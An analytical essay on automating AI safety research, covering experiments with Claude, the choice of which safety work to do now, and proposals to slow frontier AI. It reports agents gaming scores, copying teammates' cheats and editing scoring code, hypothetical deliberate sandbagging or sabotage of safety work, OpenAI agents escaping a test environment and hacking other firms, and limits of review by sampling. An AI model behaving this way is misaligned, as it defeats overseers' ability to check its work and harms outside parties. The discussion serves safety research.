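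The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these, and after they fixed them, the agents found new ones. The agents made rapid progress when given a clear score, but it was difficult to give them one that measured the right thing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good tests. This fits the forecast above, in which unclear feedback is the main obstacle to safety research.

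In August, Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which Claude tried to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models less capable. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

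Anthropic also asked 28 human safety researchers to propose methods and gave each up to eight hours. On deception, six experienced researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while Claude closed 85%. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

In another part of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. This is more directly relevant to the companies' plan, in which each generation helps to align a stronger one. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The result weakens the objection that automated safety research works only on toy models. Anthropic adds that the winning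 solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure, but the usual procedure presumably has to deal with far more than the failures in these tests.

The fixes were mostly refinements of published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used a single known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic also notes that failures can be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning. That omission is important because companies rely heavily on such training to make models more capable.

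Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. The same doubt applies to any research in which an agent raises a benchmark score. Unseen tests reduce that doubt only if they measure something different from the original tests.

The two experiments are strong evidence that AI can already speed up safety research, probably many times over, when there is a good measure of progress. They provide little evidence about whether AI can choose what to measure, because people did that work. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several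 weeks. If that weakness persists while engineering keeps getting faster, *S* could be large for tests, control and routine alignment training, but close to 1 for the conceptual questions.

### Whether people could trust the work

If a company checks everything its AI systems do as safety researchers, it will progress only as fast as its people can read, but checking very little gives those systems the power to undermine the company. Cotra considers finding an approach between these extremes a crucial step in the plan.

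Wiblin suggested that alignment might be the worst job to give an untrustworthy AI, since the AI would be working on its own restraints. Cotra replied that such an AI would have a motive to do any protective job badly. If it wanted to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon, for example, it would have a reason to do poor work on vaccines. So a company could not avoid the problem by keeping alignment work for its human staff and giving AI everything else.

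The amount of work AIs would produce is enough on its own to make it hard for people to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000.

That overstates the difficulty, because most of the output would be intermediate work and a supervisor doesn't need to read every draft. Reading a random sample also catches common faults. If 10,000 pieces of work contain the same fault and reviewers read one piece in 10,000, they have a 63% chance of seeing it. If only 100 pieces contain it, the chance is 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against sloppy research but a poor one against rare, serious sabotage.

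AI could do much of the checking. Anthropic found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but the review would still have missed the other two-thirds. A deeper problem, Lermen points out, is that a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce. But the plan would need at least a modest version of one at the start.

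Agents that check and build on one another's work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit honest code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, which its instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

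Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

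Vaid's setting resembles the automated safety research by Wen and colleagues, whose agents also shared code and findings and were also graded by a flawed automated score. Wen and colleagues do not report that gaming the score spread from one agent to another, but other agents would have reason to build on a method that scores well, even if it does so for the wrong reason. Separately, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did.

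Other results in Vaid's study are more encouraging:

- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.
- Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had accepted a cheat, though, 82% still cheated after a warning.
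- The habit did not always last. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference on a new problem largely disappeared. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

So the spread of cheating depends on the model and on how people organize the team, and companies can change both. The evidence is narrow, though. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. In another study that Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. In Anthropic's August experiment, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because the model doing the research still tends to reveal such attempts in its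 written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

An agent that cheats to get a good score leaves traces that a better test can find. A model that deliberately did slightly worse work across many safety tasks would be harder to detect, since each poor result could be an honest mistake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls this "diffuse sandbagging". It says Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from such sandbagging if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts. It rates prevention as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive, but says such misalignment is very unlikely in current models.

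METR examined this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

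The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers were reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, which made the risk low in July. The plan, however, is about a period when models can do nearly all AI research and would no longer have those limits. Anthropic would then have to rely on the safeguards and alignment training that the reviewers found less convincing.

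OpenAI's public position is similarly guarded. In September it cited the prospect of automating alignment research as one reason for automating AI research. In the same statement, it said it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned. It added that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

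The plan could still work. A company can begin with safety tasks whose results people can check, and use those results to decide how much more to hand over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of early systems even if nobody is sure of their motives. But those techniques may fail, and AI systems may help with capabilities research while deliberately doing poor work on safety. Cotra hopes that companies would then have to make this public and that governments would respond by slowing development, but people would still have to do the safety research without AI's help.

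## Which safety work to do now and which to leave for later

If AI will soon do much of the safety research, some of today's work is a waste of time, because AI will redo it better within weeks. Other work becomes more urgent, because AI can't start without it. Which is which depends partly on when AI research becomes fully automated. Nobody knows, so people have to judge a project against every plausible date:

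value of a project = sum, over possible arrival dates, of probability of that date × difference the project would make then

Suppose the chance of full automation within two years is 30%, close to the 26% that Greenblatt gave in early 2026 for the end of 2028. One project produces useful results in a year. Another produces nothing useful until it is finished in six years, but is then twice as useful as the first.

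| Full automation arrives | Probability | Value of the one-year project | Value of the six-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| In two to six years | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| After six years | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Weighted total | | 10 | 8 |

The one-year project is the better choice. Half of the six-year project's loss comes from the chance of automation within two years, and the other half comes from the chance that it arrives between years two and six.

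The table also overstates the value of the one-year project. If automation comes late, somebody else would probably have done it anyway. Lowering its value to 8 in the middle period and 4 in the late one reduces its total to 7, below the six-year project's. But if we use Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028, and split the remaining probability in the same proportions, the six-year project's total falls to about 4.6. The one-year project then scores higher with either its original or its lowered values.

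In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI comes first, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. These estimates depend on Ord's fairly late median of 2038. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2030 at the time, and by that forecast the book would lose more than half its value.

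### Whether early dates deserve extra weight

Many people working on AI safety give early dates more weight than their probability alone would justify. They argue that few people are working on the problem now, so each can make more difference if the critical period comes soon. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this argument by comparing full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. "Leverage" in the title means the difference a person could make if a given date turned out to be right.

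For work against an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. In Forethought's two sets of estimates, that future is 29% and 54% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

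Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once probably meet that bar and should focus on early dates. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should focus on even later dates. The authors admit they might have reached a different ranking if they had made the estimates on another day. Their point that the bar differs between researchers and funders is more reliable than their estimates.

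Greenblatt, commenting on *Broad Timelines*, argued that most people should focus on the possibility that AI arrives early. Work is easier to target if the world still resembles today's, and Greenblatt thinks early arrival is riskier, so there is more risk to remove. Work aimed at early arrival also tends to stay useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival is often useless if AI comes early. For example, a researcher who learns to catch misbehaving agents in 2027 will still know how in 2035. This lasting usefulness is the most persuasive reason because it holds even for someone unsure which case is riskier.

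A worked example about a two-year master's degree in public policy shows how much the choice between studying and working depends on when work will matter most. It uses Greenblatt's rough view of when the decisions that shape AI will be made, weighted by importance: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree takes a student out of work in 2027 and 2028, then makes them 40% more effective until 2036. The student gives up 15 percentage points and gains 40% of the next 45, or 18 points, so the degree is slightly better than going straight to work.

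But the author guesses that the same effort achieves three times as much before 2029 as in the following eight years. The loss then rises to 45 points, and the degree would have to double the student's effectiveness to be worth taking. The author says the factor of three may be completely wrong, but any factor above 1.2 makes going straight to work the better choice.

### Direct work or preparation

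A researcher who decides to focus on early dates can still spend the time on direct work, trying to solve safety problems now, or on preparation, so that later research done with much better AI is more productive.

*Automating AI Safety* quotes an optimistic illustration from Greenblatt of how much that later research might amount to. If AI makes safety researchers 3 times as productive for one year and 10 times as productive for the next, they would do 13 years of work at today's pace in those two years. If half of that is lost because organizations adopt AI slowly, take safety precautions and find safety work hard to speed up, about six years remain.

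Two years of direct work before this period add two years to the total. To add at least as much, two years of preparation must raise the later six years of work by at least a third. That is plausible, since preparation can reduce the delays that waste half the output. Reducing the loss from a half to about a third would be enough, as would starting to use the tenfold AI five months earlier, even with half its output still wasted.

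The answer changes with the amount of later work and with the chance that it happens at all:

| Later work, in years at today's pace | Increase needed if the period is certain | Increase needed if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 133% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 12 | 17% | 33% |

The last column matters because companies may not use their AI for safety work, or AI may become dangerous before it is useful for that work. Someone who doubts the companies' plan should lean toward direct work.

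Preparation looks much more worthwhile when many people can use the result. If one person spends two years building a tool that 100 researchers later use, the tool only has to make each of them a third of one percent more productive to justify the time. The best preparation is therefore usually something many people will use, and there is less reason for every researcher to spend two years preparing alone.

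### Work that AI will soon do better

Large engineering projects with clear tests are the best candidates for delay. If a project would take *T* months now, and AI will make it *k* times faster after a wait of *w* months, waiting brings an earlier finish when:

*w* < *T* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If AI will soon make research three times faster, a twelve-month project is worth delaying by up to eight months, but a one-month project by less than three weeks. Waiting can be worthwhile even when it makes a project finish slightly later, because the researcher can do other work in the meantime. *Automating AI Safety* compares spending seven months on one big project with doing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two more. The second plan takes one month longer but completes eleven projects instead of one.

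It makes an exception for big projects that much other research depends on, because delaying them delays everyone who would use them. One example is ControlArena, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing ways to control untrustworthy AI.

Small variations on published methods are also a poor use of a human researcher's time. Claude did well at this kind of work in Anthropic's August experiment, and an agent may be able to do in a weekend what takes a person a month.

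### Work that has to exist beforehand

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that using AI for safety work "should be a priority today already". Hobbhahn distinguished pipeline automation, in which people design a process and AI runs it, from research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. Hobbhahn thought the models of the time were ready for many pipelines but probably not for research automation.

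One of Hobbhahn's examples is a pipeline for training monitors, which are AI systems that watch other AI systems for misbehavior. One model invents complicated tasks, a second tries to do something forbidden while carrying them out, and the monitor tries to catch it. Even when the tasks are hard, the check can be simple, such as whether a file contains a certain phrase. A company could then spend a million dollars on computing power to run the pipeline and expect a better monitor. When a stronger model came out, staff could use it in the same pipeline that day.

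Hobbhahn expects AI that matches the best human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer. If safety researchers miss a generation, they lose the safety work it could have done, and the next generation is less safe as a result.

The call has held up well. The automated safety research that Anthropic reported in 2026 did what Hobbhahn thought was still out of reach, at least for problems with a clear score. But the useful kinds of preparation age at very different speeds:

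- **Benchmarks and scoring rules** last longest, because agents still need people to design tests that are hard to cheat on. Hobbhahn recommends having many measures that resist gaming, and staff whose job is to work out how an AI might be gaming them.
- **Test models with known faults** are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a hidden way. They are the only direct check on whether a detection method works, because with an ordinary model nobody knows what there is to find.
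- **Written research proposals** are cheap. A researcher who expects a project to take six months to a year can write down the plan, the controls and what would count as failure, then leave the work to agents. This suits projects that split into many parallel experiments.
- **Infrastructure** includes shared code and ready-made experimental setups. *Automating AI Safety* reports that agents sometimes changed the scoring code while fixing an unrelated error, which made results meaningless. A good setup limits which files an agent may edit.
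- **Security** has to be in place before AI can do research well enough to be worth stealing. AI can help find software flaws when the time comes, but it can't quickly rebuild a data center or change who has keys to it.
- **Habits of using AI** take time to form. A team that has already learned when to trust an agent's results will lose less of the productive period to mistakes.

Some of the advice in *Automating AI Safety* is already out of date. It suggested giving agents written guides to unfamiliar software packages, and tried the idea with Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025. Such guides make up for weaknesses that the next generation of models may not have. Locking the scoring code, however, is still as useful as it was.

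Tools that speed up safety research might speed up capabilities research too. *Automating AI Safety* argues that this risk is low because agents can already use the popular software that capabilities researchers rely on, and have trouble mainly with the obscure packages used for safety. That argument is reasonable for a guide to one of those packages, but it is weaker for general methods of managing large numbers of research agents, because those methods would be useful to any AI company.

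### Work that cannot be hurried

Some work takes years because each step depends on the one before, or because it involves slow processes in the outside world. Suppose a program includes two years of steps that AI can't shorten, and the critical period lasts one year. No amount of AI labor can fit the program into that period, so people have to start the program at least a year before the period begins.

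Physical preparation is the clearest case of work to do now. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Ajeya Cotra advises people to specialize now in whatever will be hardest for AI later, and gives the example of stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. Wiblin adds that an AI might design the perfect protective device but be no help in manufacturing ten billion of them.

Observation can be just as slow. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* noted that research on human aging depends on following slow processes for years, so an AI that arrives later will benefit from data that people start collecting now. The same is true of records of how AI systems behave over months of real use. A later AI can analyze three years of these records in an afternoon, but only if people started keeping them three years earlier.

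It is harder to decide whether conceptual research should be done now or later. In the discussion of *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one commenter proposed working on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as conceptual questions and policy, and on the methods of supervision that people need before they can use AI safely. The commenter also included problems that are hard to automate now but that a few years of human effort could make easy to automate, and gave the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center as an example. AI can finish this kind of work if a theorist can first turn a vague question into one with a checkable answer.

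The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a complementary route in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and he expects that research to help automate the conceptual part afterwards. If he is right, people can leave more of the conceptual work for later, but the experimental work has to succeed first.

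### Is most work done now marginal?

Some researchers think most current safety work adds little. They argue that today's experiments use weak stand-ins for the dangerous systems, and that AI will later do far more research than people can now.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel criticizes this view in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks it assumes that human and AI research simply add up:

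total progress = human research + AI research

In the alternative, people act as research managers, and their understanding determines how much good work they can get out of the AI:

total progress = human understanding × AI research

Suppose people have done 2 years of research and AI will do 100. In the additive model, 10% more human research adds 0.2 years, or about 0.2% of the total, so today's research is nearly worthless. In the multiplicative model, understanding the problem 10% better raises the total by 10% however much AI does, so today's research becomes more valuable as AI improves.

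Even in the additive model, current work is a small part of the total only if later AI produces a great deal. With Greenblatt's figure of six years for later work, two years of direct work now would be a quarter of the total.

A commenter objected that human understanding won't be the bottleneck for long. The commenter expected companies to be held back more by their inability to use powerful models safely, so better methods of supervision would help with everybody's problems. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can tell whether a method makes a model safer to use until the basic science the commenter wanted to postpone has been done. He noted that experts' estimates of the probability of disaster range from 0.0001% to 99%. The commenter replied that it would be enough for a safety team to be equally worried about two plans.

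Recent experience favors the multiplicative model, since Wen and colleagues' agents still relied on people for research directions and scoring. That may not last, because models are getting better at choosing the next research step. Researchers should therefore value understanding that helps them judge AI's work, and take less pride in skills that AI is about to learn.

Another worry is that an experiment on a harmless stand-in could give people a confident but false idea of how dangerous models behave, leaving them worse off at the start of the critical period than if they had done nothing. Defenders of such experiments reply that experienced researchers don't read too much into the exact numbers, but admit that junior researchers often do. The risk of being misled is a good reason to repeat important experiments on each new generation of models.

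### Handing unfinished theory to AI

People disagree most about theoretical work that would take people decades to finish, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. If AI research may be fully automated within a few years, this work looks like the first to drop.

Vladimir Nesov argues the opposite in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). A future AI can still use an unfinished theory to decide what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgment about which questions matter. Nesov therefore wants theorists to make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months that remain.

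The table at the start gives the six-year project zero value if automation comes before it is finished. If AI can continue the unfinished work, the project has some value even then. If the unfinished version is worth a sixth of the finished one, the project's total rises to 10, the same as the one-year project's.

One critic in the comments thought short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by about a factor of ten. If the unfinished work is worth a tenth of the finished theory, the total is 9.2, and the six-year project still comes out slightly behind. So the practical disagreement may be smaller than it sounds.

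The critic's other objections are harder to put into numbers. Theory takes time away from work on current models and policy. A mistaken theory could send the AI in the wrong direction. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe that their work still matters.

Commenters also asked who would run the AI. One thought company leaders would assign agents only to research they respected, so theorists should spend more time making their case and earning credentials. Another answered that outsiders can use the public models, as they do today. That is true as long as companies keep selling access to their best models and enough computing power to use them. If they stop, AI agents may never work on a theory that nobody inside the companies cares about.

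A researcher writing for Anthropic argues for putting less weight on deep theory, because definitively solving alignment could easily take many years and competition means that people can't count on being able to wait. The researcher's alternative, called Bumpers, is to "muddle through" without deep theoretical understanding, in a way that still makes a good outcome likely. Under that plan, some theory may remain unfinished without causing a disaster.

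Nesov's argument is good enough to justify keeping some theorists at work, but it also changes what they should produce. An AI that takes over their work would get less use from an elegant partial result than from a list of open problems, a record of which approaches failed and why, and, most importantly, a way to recognize a correct answer.

### Paying for AI labor

Funders face the same choice with money. Cotra said in the interview that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money was going to salaries. In a few years, AI might do better work than most of the people Open Philanthropy funds, and most of the money might go to AI models or renting chips. Cotra thought the best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready for that moment and then spend them very fast.

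AI labor is much easier to buy in bulk than human labor. A foundation that wants 500 more safety researchers has to find, train and manage them. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour, so $10 million would buy about 450,000 hours of their work. But the foundation would need well-designed problems for the agents, or they would produce a lot of unreliable results.

The plan also depends on companies being willing to sell computing power and access to their best models. They may want the computing power for their own research, or keep the models private because they are dangerous. A funder could then be unable to spend billions of dollars at the time they were meant to be used. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for benchmarks and proposals in advance, arranging access to models and computing power, and testing the process with small grants. They should also keep funding people, since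 somebody has to decide what the agents work on.

### Gambles that backfire if there is more time

Most badly timed projects waste effort. A desperate measure can make things worse, which puts negative numbers into the calculation. Suppose a gamble would be worth 30 if full automation came within two years, three times as much as the one-year project. But it would do damage worth 10 if automation came in two to six years and 20 if it came later. With the probabilities in the opening table, its value is:

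0.3 × 30 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

The 2025 revision of the Takeoff Speeds model warned against this kind of gamble. For example, people worried about AI could sound the alarm too early or too loudly and have no credibility left when governments were ready to listen.

Ord worries about naming dates for a similar reason. Forecasters may name a year as the midpoint of a wide range, but most people take it as a deadline and feel entitled to complain when it passes. Ord also advises against compromising one's values to please the people who currently run the companies and governments, because others may be in charge by the time it matters.

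With Clark's 60% chance of automation by the end of 2028, the gamble's value rises to about 12, which is higher than either project's. But the gamble needs much more support than one person's confidence about the date, because it looks harmful on another informed forecast. Picking the wrong one-year project mostly wastes a researcher's own year, while destroying the field's credibility also damages the work of everyone with a different forecast.

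A reversible step can often provide much of the benefit of a drastic one. A researcher can spend six months on an urgent problem without giving up a long-term position. A foundation can agree in advance on how to approve emergency grants within days, and keep most of its money until those grants are needed.

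## Buying time and watching for warning signs

Choosing projects well makes better use of whatever time is left. Companies and governments could also create more time by slowing the development of more capable AI. How much a delay helps depends on when it comes, and timing it well requires noticing that AI research is speeding up.

### When extra time is worth most

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He thinks it was fair to object in 2023 that nobody would know what to do with the extra time. He compares alignment research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious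 deception or cyberattacks. Current models can do these things, so researchers can now study the failures they want to prevent.

AI labor makes time gained later even more valuable. If AI makes safety researchers ten times as productive, a month of delay adds ten months of work at today's pace, compared with one month before AI is any help. But researchers get this larger gain only if they keep their access to the best AI during the delay.

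Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* adds uses of time that have little to do with research. Governments can respond, and people at AI companies can form more accurate beliefs and start acting on them. A company that has built a dangerous model can also do the extra work of making it safe (the "alignment tax"), which it can't do before the model exists. Stein-Perlman concludes that, roughly speaking, time is more valuable near the end, but how much more is unclear even for a single goal. Early time is probably better for recruiting and training new researchers, because they then have longer to contribute.

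Delay can also let rivals catch up, and a leading company that uses up its lead now can't use it to slow down later. In Stein-Perlman's example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would stop the leaders and let everyone else close the gap. Higher prices for computing power would slow all companies about equally, and limiting the spread of ideas would mostly slow the followers. Stein-Perlman recommends that anyone slowing AI early try to preserve the leaders' advantage, so that the leaders can slow down again.

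Another problem is that chips can pile up during a pause. Suppose companies stop all training and work on algorithms for six months but keep buying chips at the usual rate. When they restart, they have as much computing power as they would have had anyway, and only their algorithms are six months behind. If compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the six-month pause delays their models by only about 2.7 months, the time normal progress takes to close the gap. A long pause might do better, because companies with nothing to train would probably buy fewer chips.

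Early delay may also be easier to get, since companies have less revenue at stake and less reason to fear that a rival is about to build something decisive. If a late month of delay is worth five early ones, giving up a certain early month for a chance at a late one makes sense only if that chance is above 20%. Stein-Perlman thinks people rarely face this choice, because a policy that slows AI now makes similar policies more likely later. Early on, the best approach may be to set up ways to slow AI and save most of the slowing for later.

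### Slowing down together

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would take an agreement among several well-funded companies in several countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips have many other uses. A company that kept going in secret could take the lead. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

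Anthropic noted that countries have verified arms agreements before, including the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but that building the verification systems took decades. The company could pause alone immediately, but it argued that this would mainly change which company was in front. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not consider the statement "a genuine call to slow down". The following week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI's leaders called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary.

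The companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two companies may both prefer to slow down together, but each can gain by racing if the other slows down and loses by slowing down if the other races. Promises to slow down don't change this unless each company can check whether the other is keeping them.

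In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the option, which may be why so many people signed. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would support slowing down now.

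### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei went further in a September essay, calling for outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, limits on the pace of AI agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, explains that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Testers could block a model's training as well as its release, and a company could not continue past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

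Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. A government agency could then extend the wait substantially. In the meantime, the company would continue its research with older models.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei may lengthen it over time. Anthropic's staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, which makes the extra days more useful than they would be under a complete freeze. Anthropic also delayed pre-training of its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals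 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The waiting period itself would add much less time than Amodei says would help. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic loses control. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 days to almost a year. But the delay would be that long only if nobody made progress during the waits, and the older models would still be doing research.

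Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for this by using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

Four months could still matter, because if AI made safety research five times faster, researchers could do about 21 months of work at today's pace in 126 days. This assumes that safety researchers have the best models and that AI can help with the parts of alignment that are hard to score. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that even AI-assisted research would solve the problem within a year or two, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

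That is much longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months most of the time. A four-month delay fits within that lead, but a delay of several years would require an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, values its benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a deal with China. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take and whether China would accept a deal, and a waiting period would not settle either question.

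The rule also depends on what counts as "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could improve its models in small steps and never have to wait if the threshold is too high, while even minor updates would trigger a wait if it is too low. Regulators would need a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has yet.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can often afford requirements that would ruin smaller competitors. However, these rules would exempt companies well behind the frontier, and the wait would most hurt companies with the strongest new models, including Anthropic. Capture is a greater risk in details such as who licenses the testers and who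 sets the capability thresholds.

Sacks had made a different argument in September, when he asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He has a point about permission, since Anthropic delayed its own training run without asking anyone. But a company acting alone has to worry about its rivals, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems that only the government can resolve. Anthropic chose 14 days but recommends 60 to 90, which gives some idea of how much competition limits what one company will do.

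### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. On July 20, it also shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in mid-August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested safeguards on smaller runs.

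Closer monitoring would slow research for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference, the running of models, takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference itself. If all research computing needed that much monitoring and the number of chips stayed fixed, about 83% of the chips' capacity would remain for research. By Greenblatt's rule, research would then go about 8% slower, which is a modest loss in exchange for knowing what the agents are doing.

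The August restrictions on Astra were a response to early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, computing power for other models rose 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop in Astra's. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra's share of the reinforcement learning compute in the analysis fell from about a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

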